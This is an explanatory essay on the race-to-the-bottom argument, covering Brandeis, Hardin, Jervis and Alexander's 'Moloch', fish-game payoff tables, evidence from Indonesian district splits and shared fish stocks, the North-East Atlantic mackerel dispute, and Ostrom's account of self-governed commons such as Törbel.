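# Competition, resource destruction and war: the race-to-the-bottom argument and its limits

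## What does the race-to-the-bottom argument claim?

In a race to the bottom, competitors each lower a standard or take more of something to avoid losing ground, and all of them end up worse off. The usual examples are states that loosen company law to attract firms, fishing fleets that empty a sea, and rival powers that spend heavily on weapons without becoming safer. The argument does not depend on greed or malice. Each party's best choice for itself can leave the group worse off than a joint choice would, which social scientists call a collective-action problem.

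In its full form the argument goes well beyond falling standards. It starts from ordinary competition, reaches war, and adds a claim about why agreements do not stop the process. It has five links:

1. Competitors gain by taking more or protecting less. A boat that ignores the closed season lands more fish, and a state with looser company law earns more in fees.
2. Rivals must follow or lose. The boats that stay in port and the states that keep their rules see the business go elsewhere.
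3. Shared resources and standards therefore decline. Once everyone has followed, nobody keeps the advantage, but the fish or the safeguard has gone.
4. The same pressure among states produces arming and war.
5. Agreements to stop fail when the sacrifices they require are large.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A state might gain by loosening its rules while its neighbours keep theirs, if few firms would move for the difference. Two countries might fish a stock to collapse without fighting over it.

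### Where the argument comes from

The legal version of the argument is the oldest. In 1933 the United States Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida law that charged chain stores higher licence fees than independent shops. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in part and explained how American corporations had grown so large. States had long capped the capital a company could raise. New York's cap was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. Then smaller states that wanted the revenue from charters removed their caps, and companies incorporated there while doing most of their business where they always had.

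New York dropped its ceiling in 1890, after companies had begun to leave for New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, arguing that the firm would otherwise get one from New Jersey. The concessions did not stop the outflow. In the first seven months of 1899 New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations, with more than $2 billion of authorised capital. Brandeis called the competition between states a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". He thought the industrial states still believed in their limits but gave them up because keeping them had become futile.

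Brandeis's word was "laxity", though later writers often credit him with the phrase "race to the bottom". The law professor William Cary revived the complaint in 1974 in "Federalism and Corporate Law: Reflections Upon Delaware", which called for national standards because Delaware, by then the most popular state for large companies to incorporate in, was lowering standards in the other states. Murdock's *Delaware* (1978), a law-review article on the same state, used "The Race to the Bottom" in its subtitle.

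The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its best-known resource example in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Herders graze cattle on a pasture open to all. Suppose there are ten herders, an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner, and the grass it eats is a loss of 2 to the group. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, 0.2, and so gains 0.8, while the group as a whole loses 1. The same calculation applies to every herder and every additional cow, so the herd grows until the pasture fails. Hardin thought only private ownership or coercion that the users accept could prevent this.

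The standard source for the argument as applied to war is Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so a state content with the status quo may still arm for fear that others will. Its arms then frighten its neighbours, which is the security dilemma. A country that depends on foreign supplies may also try to control the places they come from, because it cannot be sure of getting them in wartime. Jervis gives this as part of the explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

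Officials have reasoned this way without help from theorists. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favoured building, but he did not mention the case in which neither country built a railway.

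In *Meditations on Moloch*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2014) puts all these cases under one rule. When competitors pursue one thing, someone finds a way to do better by giving up something else of value. Those who take the opportunity prosper, and those who refuse drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. Alexander calls this pressure Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice. His fourteen examples include fish farmers who pollute their own lake, sweatshops, arms races, and governments that compete for firms by offering low taxes.

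"Follow or lose" covers two mechanisms in these examples. The first is choice under threat. A garment maker who would like to pay higher wages keeps them low because cheaper rivals would otherwise take the business. The second is selection, which involves no choice. On Alexander's imaginary island of rats, the sects that spend time on art find less food and leave fewer descendants, until no rat makes art. Selection of this kind works only if the losers disappear. Firms do go bankrupt, but states seldom vanish, and Jervis thinks that their being so hard to destroy is one of the main reasons international life is not more violent.

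Alexander names four things that can keep the race from reaching the bottom: spare resources, physical limits, competition that happens to serve people's wants, and coordination. An Ethiopian coffee plantation desperate to cut costs will lose its American buyers if it cuts quality too far, and its workers if it cuts wages too far. Alexander expects new technology to weaken these restraints, so he hopes for a single overseer with power over every competitor.

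### Two states and one fish stock

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A small example from it shows what the argument needs to work. Two states, A and B, share a fish stock, and each can restrain its fleet or overfish. If both restrain their fleets, the stock stays healthy and each gets 3. If both overfish, the stock shrinks and each gets 1. If only one overfishes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

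| | B restrains | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A overfishes** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by overfishing and 3 by showing restraint. If B overfishes, A gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by showing restraint. A gets one unit more by overfishing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both overfish and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint.

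Mutual overfishing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in this game, because if both states restrain, either can move from 3 to 4 by overfishing, and if only one restrains, it can move from 0 to 1 by overfishing too. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The extra unit that a state gains by overfishing while the other restrains is called the temptation. That state is also free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without contributing, since part of its catch is fish that the other state left in the water.

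Now suppose a state that limits its fishing closes its ports to a neighbour that overfishes. The closure lowers the lone overfisher's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

| | B restrains | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A overfishes** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, 3 against 2. If B overfishes, A still does better by overfishing, 1 against 0. Leaving aside randomised choices, the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both overfish. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so the obstacle is doubt about whether they will, not the temptation to take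 advantage of them.

The assurance A needs depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that B restrains. Restraint then brings A an average of 3*p*, and overfishing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half, so A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. A needs more assurance if restraining alone would leave it worse off. If a lone restrainer lost 4 instead of getting 0, for example, *p* would have to be above five-sixths. Similarly, Jervis argues that a hunter who will starve unless he eats that day is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

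An outsider who sees only a depleted stock cannot tell whether two states stuck at a payoff of 1 each are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each state to see what the other is doing, through inspectors, published catch figures or a visible first cut. In a prisoner's dilemma, perfect information does not help, because each state would overfish even if it knew the other would hold back. The states will hold back only if something changes the payoffs or they expect to meet again.

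Jervis points out that defection is no longer the only rational choice when a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely. Suppose each state limits its catch until the other overfishes, and then overfishes every year after that. A state that breaks the bargain gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If it values next year's catch at a fraction *d* of this year's, it does at least as well by keeping the bargain when *d* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third, so only a very impatient state would cheat.

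The same sum makes the claim about large sacrifices more exact. A party's sacrifice is what it loses by keeping to an agreement instead of acting alone. Multiplying every payoff in the first table by ten makes the sacrifice ten times as large but leaves the threshold for *d* at one third. A fixed penalty, however, can become too small as payoffs grow. A fine of 2 deters cheating when the temptation is 1 but not when it is 10.

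Repeated dealing is less able to sustain cooperation when the temptation to cheat grows faster than the loss from a breakdown. Under a stricter fishing treaty, each state might get 5, a cheat could take 8, and each would get 1, as before, if the treaty collapsed. The threshold would then rise from one third to three sevenths. So the claim that agreements fail when sacrifices are large needs a further premise, either that penalties do not keep pace with the stakes or that deeper cuts raise the temptation faster than they raise what everyone stands to lose.

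### One pattern or several problems?

The main objection to treating all these cases as one is that they may be different problems that need different remedies. One of Alexander's own examples is an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who stops or fails to enforce the rule. Everybody hates the rule, but if they all stopped on the same morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, so the country's problem is one of assurance. The garment makers have a different problem, because even if they all promised to raise wages, each would still gain by undercutting the rest.

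Enforcement from above would solve both, as Alexander could reply, but a ruler is a burdensome and dangerous way to solve a problem that a public announcement might end.

In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that a security dilemma as commonly defined need not have the effects that writers ascribe to it. Wagner would rather model the general problem of how parties enforce agreements without a government above them.

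*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, accuses Alexander of pessimism and of assuming that people are wholly selfish, and proposes 95% selfishness instead. That figure could mean that each state adds 5% of the other's payoff to its own. In the original fish game, each state would still overfish, because joining a neighbour in restraint would be worth 3.15 and overfishing alone would still be worth 4. If overfishing alone paid only 3.1, restraint would be the better response to a neighbour's restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. A little concern for others can therefore change the game only when the temptation to overfish is small.

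The phrase "race to the bottom" also combines two claims that the legal scholar Peter Swire separates: that competition between jurisdictions makes rules laxer, and that the result is bad. David Vogel believes that competition often makes rules stricter. Judge Ralph Winter, on company law, and Richard Revesz, on environmental law, accept that competition may loosen rules but think the result can be desirable, whereas Cary thought it harmful. In terms of the fish example, they dispute the payoff of 1 in the corner of the table. If two states would each get 5 by loosening a rule together and only 3 by keeping it, the pressure to follow a neighbour benefits both, and a treaty to stop the race would make both worse off.

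## Do more competitors use up a shared resource faster?

The fish game in the last section had two players, but many shared resources have dozens of users. The race-to-the-bottom argument implies that every new user makes the depletion worse. Standard economic models also predict this, although in them the first few rivals cause most of the damage. Studies of forests, fish stocks and rivers mostly fit the models, but it is harder to show that competition is the cause, because places with many users often have weak enforcement as well.

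### From one user to open access

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon analysed the economics of the problem fourteen years before Hardin's essay. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries happens because the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch minus the costs of fishing, including what the crew could have earned elsewhere. The owner of a field collects this surplus and limits use of the field so that the surplus lasts. Nobody owns the fish in the sea, so any surplus attracts more boats until it is gone.

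A numerical example shows how the surplus shrinks as the number of users grows. Suppose *n* users share a fishery and each chooses how many boat-days to fish. One user fishes *x* boat-days, and all users together fish *X*. Each boat-day earns 120 − *X* after costs, because each boat finds fewer fish when there are more boats. The user therefore earns *x*(120 − *X*).

Now let that user consider a little more effort. An extra boat-day earns 120 − *X*, but it also lowers the return on each of the user's other boat-days by 1, which costs the user *x*. Extra effort pays as long as 120 − *X* is larger than *x*, so the user stops where *x* = 120 − *X*. All the users are alike, so *X* = *nx*. Substituting gives *x* = 120/(*n* + 1), and total effort is

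*X* = 120*n*/(*n* + 1).

This is the game's Nash equilibrium. Each boat-day then earns 120 − *X*, which equals *x*, so each user's profit is *x*².

| Users | Effort per user | Total effort | Profit per user | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Open access | – | 120 | 0 | 0 |

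With 11 users, a user who adds a boat-day earns about 10 from it but loses about 10 on its own boat-days already at sea, so it has no reason to add one. The other ten users, who have 100 boat-days in total, would lose about 100 from the addition. Like Hardin's herders, each user counts only its own part of the loss, and that part shrinks as the number of users grows. A sole owner would have stopped at 60 boat-days.

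The last row is Gordon's case. Under open access anyone may use the resource without limit or rule, so newcomers arrive as long as a boat-day earns any surplus. They stop when total effort reaches 120 and the surplus is zero. The fishers still earn what they could earn elsewhere, but the 3,600 surplus that the fishery could have yielded is lost. Adding a second user raises total effort by 20, while going from five users to eleven raises it by only 10.

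Each group in the table could earn more by agreeing to a total effort of 60 and sharing the profit equally. Two users would then work 30 boat-days each and earn 1,800 instead of 1,600. But if one keeps to 30, the other does best by working 45 and earning 2,025. With 11 users, the agreed share is about 5.5 boat-days and 327 in profit, while a single user who cheated could earn 1,071. If the users punish cheating by returning to the equilibrium for good, the calculation in the last section shows how much they must value future profit for the agreement to hold. With two users, each must value a unit of next year's profit at least 0.53 times as much as a unit of this year's. The minimum rises to 0.64 with five users and 0.77 with eleven.

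Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found a similar limit in a fuller model of a fishery. When fish move around a lot, threats of retaliation can sustain an agreement only among fairly few users, unless the users are unusually patient. The number also depends on costs.

### A stock that grows back

The table covers a single season, so it cannot show whether the fish run out, which depends on how quickly they breed. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) model two countries that fish the same stock year after year. The fish they leave each year determine how many there are to catch the next.

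The unfished stock is set to 1. If the countries leave a quantity *s* at the end of a season, the next season starts with the square root of *s* (*s* to the power 0.5), so 0.25 grows back to 0.5. Each country's satisfaction is the logarithm of its catch, so each further tonne adds less than the one before. Each country values next year's satisfaction at 0.9 of this year's. The growth exponent, 0.5, times the discount factor, 0.9, is 0.45.

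A single manager weighs another tonne caught now against what that tonne would produce later, and the best policy is to leave 45% of the fish in the water every season. A country with rivals knows that they will catch part of whatever it spares. In equilibrium each country catches 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22 times, the quantity that remains when everyone has finished. This ratio does not change with the number of countries, but the remainder does. The share left by *n* countries is

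0.45/(*n* − 0.45(*n* − 1)).

*Fish Wars*, a later paper, extends the two-country model to any number of participants.

| Countries | Share of the stock each catches | Share left in the sea | Long-run yearly catch, all countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 25% of the unfished stock |
| 2 | 35% | 29% | 21% |
| 5 | 17% | 14% | 12% |

With this growth rule, the share of the stock left each year is also the size at which the stock settles, as a fraction of its unfished size. Five rivals therefore end up with a stock at 14% of its unfished size. They take a bigger share of the stock each year than joint managers would, but it is so much smaller that they land less than half as much. If joint management breaks up, the five land more only in the first year, when they take about 39% of the unfished stock instead of 25%. In the second year they land about 22%.

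So competition in this model shrinks the stock without wiping it out, because the growth rule lets small stocks recover quickly. A stock at 1% of its natural size grows to 10% in a single year. A species that breeds slowly, or fails to breed below some minimum number, could disappear under the same catch shares. The result also depends on patience. A sole owner who values next year's catch half as much as this year's leaves 25% of the fish, fewer than two patient rivals leave between them, so a badly depleted stock is not proof of competition.

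Levhari and Mirman point out that the countries in this model respond only to the number of fish, not to what their rivals did before, so none of them can reward restraint or punish cheating. The model therefore describes rivals with no working agreement. The number of rivals is also fixed. When Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, let boats enter and leave the fishery, several outcomes became possible both with and without cooperation, so we can't safely conclude that competition brings too many boats and too few fish.

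*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a careful population, whose government rewards people for consuming less when the resource is scarce, alongside greedy populations, whose governments all allow heavy consumption and choose only how heavy. As the number of greedy populations grows, the resource falls or at best holds steady. It still settles above zero, however many there are, if the reward makes restraint the better choice for a member of the careful population even when the resource is almost gone and the rest of that population is also holding back. In the numerical examples, the lower limit is about 28% of full abundance with a large reward and about 9% with a smaller one. Without such a reward, the resource dwindles towards zero.

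Vahmian and Paarporn set aside another kind of equilibrium, in which the resource is already ruined. No government has a reason to stop extracting if the others extract so much that it could not save the resource by stopping. There are infinitely many such equilibria, and the model gives no grounds to think real governments would avoid them.

### Indonesia's new districts

A clean test would add competitors and change nothing else. Indonesia came fairly close after President Suharto fell in 1998. New laws moved control of district forest offices from the ministry in Jakarta to elected district governments, and then the districts began to split. The number of districts on the main forest islands of Sumatra, Kalimantan, Sulawesi and Papua rose from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008.

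*The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2012) uses these splits to study logging. District officials decide how much logging to allow, and a firm that wants to cut more than the legal quota has to bribe them. Estimates put the illegal share of Indonesia's logging as high as 60% to 80%, so official statistics were of little use for measuring it. The researchers instead used satellite images, which show cleared land in 250-metre squares, and found that nearly 49,000 square kilometres of forest disappeared between 2000 and 2008.

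They then compared each province with others on the same island as its number of districts grew. Each split needed its own act of parliament, and a national moratorium delayed new splits from 2004 to 2006, so the timing depended a good deal on bureaucratic delay. Deforestation was not already rising faster in provinces about to gain a district. Adding one district raised a province's deforestation by 3.85% in the same year and by 8.2% after three years. It also cut local wood prices by about 3.3%. The price drop matters because a boom in timber demand would also have increased logging but would have raised prices.

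Burgess and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that loggers take advantage of weak enforcement while a new district sets up its own forest office. If that were the cause, the extra clearing should shrink as the new office settles in, but it grew over the three years. It should also occur mainly in the part of the old district that came under a new capital, but the researchers found little difference between the two parts. A larger legal quota can't account for the results either, because clearing rose by about 10% per added district in the parks and protected forests where all logging is illegal.

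These checks deal with a temporary lapse but do not exclude a lasting one, in which small districts are permanently worse at policing their forests or easier to bribe. Deforestation would then rise and stay high in both parts of the old district, as it did. But the other districts in the province also began to clear more forest as soon as one district split, and a lapse in the new district would not explain that. If extra timber from the split district were lowering the price, the others would have had a reason to cut less. Burgess and colleagues think the other districts were reacting to the extra logging they expected from the new district once it was fully running.

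A model much like the one with the boat-days can also predict the size of the effect. At the start of the period, an average province had 5.5 districts producing logs, and the price data imply that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2.3%. With these figures, the model predicts an increase of 3.4% for each added district. That is close to the immediate effect but less than half of the effect after three years, so this simple kind of competition explains the early part of the rise better than the rest.

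Indonesia's forests are not quite a shared resource, however. A tree that one district spares stays in that district, whereas a fish that one boat spares may be caught by another. The districts instead share a provincial timber market, because Indonesia bans the export of raw logs and moving logs across provincial borders is costly. A single authority over a whole province would hold timber back to keep the price up, while several authorities undercut one another. The arithmetic is the same as for the fishery, except that 120 − *X* is a price instead of a catch per boat. The Indonesian result therefore supports the claim that more competitors extract more, but it is weaker evidence for Hardin's claim that common ownership ruins a pasture.

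Districts received a share of oil and gas revenue, which varied with world prices. When this revenue rose, officials allowed less logging, presumably because they had more to lose if they were removed over illegal timber. Over half of this effect disappeared within a few years, and Burgess and colleagues suggest that the higher revenue had by then helped more corrupt coalitions into office.

### Fish stocks and rivers that cross borders

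Fish stocks that move between countries' waters are closer to the models. McWhinnie (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries*, asked whether stocks shared by more countries are in worse condition. The study covers 208 stocks that supply almost 40% of the world's marine catch by volume. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had graded them from underexploited to depleted, using data up to 1994 and 2002. McWhinnie counted the countries in whose waters each stock was caught, which ranged from one to 28 per stock, and allowed for price, climate, breeding speed and the countries' wealth.

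A stock shared by two countries had a 7% higher risk of overfishing and a 14% higher risk of depletion than a stock fished by only one. With five countries the risks were 28% and 60% higher, and with ten countries they were 56% and 136% higher. These increases are relative to small starting risks. Only 6% to 8% of the stocks were depleted in either period, so even a 136% increase makes a rare outcome somewhat more than twice as common.

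The result is less certain than it looks, because stocks that many countries share differ from other stocks in ways that the data may not record. To reduce this problem, McWhinnie compared each stock only with itself at two dates eight years apart. The estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The countries fishing a stock rarely change much in eight years, so this was a weak test, but it means that most of the evidence comes from comparing different species in different seas.

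It is also hard to know who counts as a competitor. In the models, each country is a single user making one decision. A country that cannot control its own fleet behaves more like hundreds of users, and McWhinnie notes that poor enforcement would look the same in the data as a larger number of countries. The study tried to measure how well countries manage their waters with general ratings of political and economic risk, political institutions and economic freedom, but found no reliable effect from any of them. Records of fisheries management would have been misleading because governments often bring in strict rules only after a stock has collapsed.

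Salenius (2021), in *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, followed almost 1,300 shared stocks from 1980 to 2014 and counted the countries that actually fished each one. A 2.7-fold increase in the number of countries (from three to about eight, for example) was associated with a 12% higher risk of collapse and a 15% higher risk of overexploitation. The average risk of collapse was 13.7%, so a 12% increase is less than two percentage points. Salenius judged a stock's condition by comparing its catch with its highest recorded catch, which is a rough guide because a strict quota that protects the fish also lowers the catch and can look like a collapse.

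A smaller group of stocks had scientific estimates of the actual weight of fish in the sea. For these, Salenius could compare each stock with itself over time, which removes the fixed differences that troubled the earlier study. A 10% rise in the number of countries went with a fall of nearly 3% in the weight of fish. This calculation leaves out stocks more than twice the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, on the reasoning that a decline from that size is not mismanagement. When Salenius included them, the effect was no longer clear.

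The state of the stock may also affect how many fleets compete for it. When a stock declines, some fleets leave, which would hide part of the harm that crowding does. But a rise in the price of tuna, say, would attract more countries and make each of them fish harder, which would make crowding look more harmful than it is. Neither study can fully separate these effects from the effect of crowding.

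Salenius found that, among stocks fished by the same number of countries, those where a few countries took most of the catch were in worse condition. This does not fit the simple model, in which a dominant user has more to lose from depletion and so should show more restraint. Salenius suggests that countries with very unequal shares find it harder to agree. If so, the number of users matters partly because it affects their chances of reaching an agreement. Among stocks managed by regional fisheries organisations, Salenius found no clear effect of the number of users, but nearly all of those stocks have many users, so there was little variation to learn from.

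A 2002 study by the economist Hilary Sigman found more pollution in international rivers than in domestic ones. Salenius reports that the reason was free riding, since a country that pollutes a river near its border leaves part of the harm to its neighbour. A later study by Sigman and Sheila Olmstead found that dams are more common in border areas where a country downstream bears part of the harm. Because the harm flows only downstream, the country there cannot retaliate by polluting the river in turn. It therefore lacks the kind of threat that might hold a fishing agreement together.

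### The mackerel dispute

Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic move through the waters of the European Union, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland, and the high seas between them, where Russian boats also fish. In the late 2000s the fish spread north-west in large numbers. Iceland and the Faroe Islands claimed bigger shares, the older fishing nations were slow to reduce theirs, and for years the national quotas added up to more than scientists advised.

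Salenius modelled this fishery together with the herring and blue whiting that live alongside the mackerel, with Norway, the EU and Iceland as the three players. When they compete, the mackerel stock is depleted, whether or not each player allows for how the three species eat and crowd one another. If they cooperate and allow for these interactions, the fishery is worth 91% more than if they do neither.

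The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which provides the scientific advice, recommended a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, up from about 174,000 tonnes the previous year (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, 30 September). The advice rose because the spawning stock had risen above the precautionary limit, the level below which scientists advise extra caution. Crossing that limit changes the advice sharply, so a doubling of the recommended catch does not mean that there are twice as many fish.

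The next day NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) described the same recommendation as an 11% cut. Both descriptions can be right if one starts from the old advice and the other from what the fleets actually catch. An 11% cut to 352,000 tonnes would start from about 395,000 tonnes, more than twice what the scientists had advised for 2026. If so, the countries overshot the advice and the estimate of the stock improved anyway. A good year for young fish or a revised estimate can outweigh one season's fishing, so the improvement is weak evidence that the overshoot did no harm.

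Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that British fishermen and processors welcomed the higher figure but also asked for a wider international agreement. European supermarkets have also pressed for one, and in October they called for a long-term solution for both mackerel and herring, according to Sturgeon (2026) in *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*.

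Some governments have begun to penalise overfishing. In June 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing on the region's high seas, adopted limits on mackerel. The EU, Britain and Iceland decided to apply the limits in their own waters too, and to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the agreed amount, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). A port closure like this one turned the last section's fish game into a stag hunt. The real closure may have less effect, because Russian boats can still land their fish in Russia.

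### The state of the world's fish stocks

The FAO's latest worldwide assessment, published in June 2026, classed 62.4% of fish stocks as biologically sustainable, leaving 37.6% overfished, according to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries (MSC, 2026). The previous assessment classed 64.5% as sustainable. Part of the change may be an artefact, because the FAO used a new method and covered more stocks.

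An overfished stock has shrunk too far to produce its largest sustainable catch, but it may be far from collapse. The percentage of stocks that are overfished also counts small and large stocks equally. In the FAO's 2025 review, 35.5% of stocks were overfished, but 77.2% of the fish landed came from sustainable stocks, according to the trade magazine World Fishing. The biggest fisheries are therefore in better condition than the 35.5% figure suggests.

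Overfishing has increased over the long run, but it has not risen in step with the number of competing countries. McWhinnie cites FAO figures in which the share of overfished stocks rose from 10% in the early 1970s to 30% by the late 1990s. During those years coastal states extended their control of the sea, in most cases from three nautical miles to 200, and could shut foreign fleets out of waters that had been open to everyone. As a result, fewer countries must have been competing for many stocks, yet overfishing kept rising. Domestic fleets often replaced the foreign ones, and a government may control the boats in its own waters well or hardly at all.

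The latest FAO report shows how much that control matters. In *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, Wyke (2026) points out a stark gap between well-managed fisheries, which tend to have healthy stocks, and the rest, and takes this as proof that good management works. Some of the gap may come from wealth, since rich countries can afford good management and also have better data and fewer people who depend on fishing for food.

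## Can users of a shared resource restrain themselves without a ruler?

A long tradition holds that only an authority above the users of a shared resource can manage it well. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them live in a state of war, because they can't rely on promises that nobody enforces. In his view, they escape it by submitting to a sovereign.

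Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, reasoned similarly about pastures and pollution. Society does not stop bank robbers by appealing to their consciences, and it uses meters and fines to stop shoppers from occupying parking spaces all day. Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Taxes are one example, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience.

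Hardin's phrase could describe a distant state or a village meeting. Ten years later he was less flexible, writing that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, "a 'Leviathan,' to use Hobbes's term". Alexander hopes for an overseer that is a superintelligent AI sharing human values.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed the idea that users cannot escape the trap by themselves. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examines why some groups of users restrain themselves and others fail to.

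### A ruler who makes mistakes

Ostrom first examines what a ruler would have to know. In her example, two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. An agency that fines every overgrazer 2 solves this prisoner's dilemma, because a herder who overgrazes alone then earns only 9.

Suppose the agency is right only 70% of the time. It fines 70% of those who overgraze and, by mistake, 30% of those who don't. If the other herder shows restraint, restraint earns an average of 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 and overgrazing earns 11 − 1.4 = 9.6. Overgrazing also earns more if the other herder overgrazes. So both overgraze and each gets −1.4, which is worse than having no agency. The fine works only if the agency is right more than 75% of the time, and this calculation leaves out the cost of running the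 agency.

The cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed even though the Canadian government had licensed the fishermen and set yearly catch limits since 1977. According to Coastal Wiki's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the government relied on faulty data, underestimated scientists' warnings and kept quotas high to protect jobs. In 1992 it had to stop the fishing, which directly affected around 19,000 fishers and other workers. Changes in the ecosystem, such as more seals, may have worsened the collapse. The case shows that central control can fail, but is not evidence that the fishermen would have done better alone.

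### The pastures of Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry mountainside in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom's account of it draws on the anthropologist Robert Netting. Families own their gardens, grain fields and hay meadows, but the villagers hold the high summer pastures and the forests in common. In 1483 residents formed an association to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought a field in Törbel did not gain the right to graze cattle on the summer pasture or cut timber.

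In Törbel, a rule written in 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Hardin's herders could always add another animal, but a Törbel family must first have the hay for it, so the village's supply of winter fodder limits the number of cows on the mountain.

The rule is also easy to enforce. All the cows go up to hired herdsmen, who have to count them at once because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. A family that hid a cow from the count would lose cheese. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit and keeps half of each fine.

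The villagers share out timber with similar care. A forester marks the trees that are ready, and teams from the households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then draw lots for the stacks, so nobody gains by making one larger than the rest.

The villagers of Törbel had used both common and private ownership for at least five centuries, so common ownership there was not a relic from a time before private property. Netting thought common ownership suits land that yields little per hectare, yields it unreliably and is useful only in large areas. The pastures stayed productive for centuries, although late marriage and emigration also limited the number of people who depended on them. Netting did not think Törbel was typical of all Alpine villages, but Tobias Haller and colleagues show that other Swiss organisations have also managed common pastures and forests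 for several centuries.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom compared Törbel with other arrangements in Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had lasted between a hundred and a thousand years. Their rules differed, but they had these features in common, the last of them only in the larger systems:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Without this, outsiders could take whatever the users saved.
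2. The rules fit local conditions. In the Spanish district of Alicante, which has long had a dam, farmers buy water at a Sunday auction. In Valencia, which had no large dam until 1951, they take water in turn.
3. Most of the people who have to follow the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
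6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Valencia's water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and decides cases on the spot, without lawyers.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems work in layers. Seven of Valencia's canals have their own officials, who meet to decide together when to bring in the rules for low water.

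Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that a group needs every item on it. The cases it came from had all survived, so they could not by themselves show whether failed groups had the same features. Ostrom therefore then examined fisheries and irrigation schemes that had failed.

### Why restraint can last

Ostrom's villagers dealt with one another for generations, and the repeated fish game shows why that matters. Let *T* be what a user gets by cheating while the others hold back, *R* what each gets when all hold back, and *P* what each gets once cooperation has broken down. As before, one breach ends cooperation for good, and *d* measures how much a user values the future. Keeping the bargain is then worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total, and breaking it is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good when

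*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the fish game's payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, this again gives one third. If *T* rises to 9 and nothing else changes, the threshold is 6/8, or three quarters. The gain from cheating grows from 1 to 6, while the yearly loss after a breakdown is still 2, so only patient users will hold back.

With a temptation that large, the two could instead take turns overfishing. Each would average 4.5 a year rather than 3, and a *d* of only one eighth would sustain the arrangement. Taking turns is often easier than constant restraint when one user at a time can make much better use of a resource than several at once.

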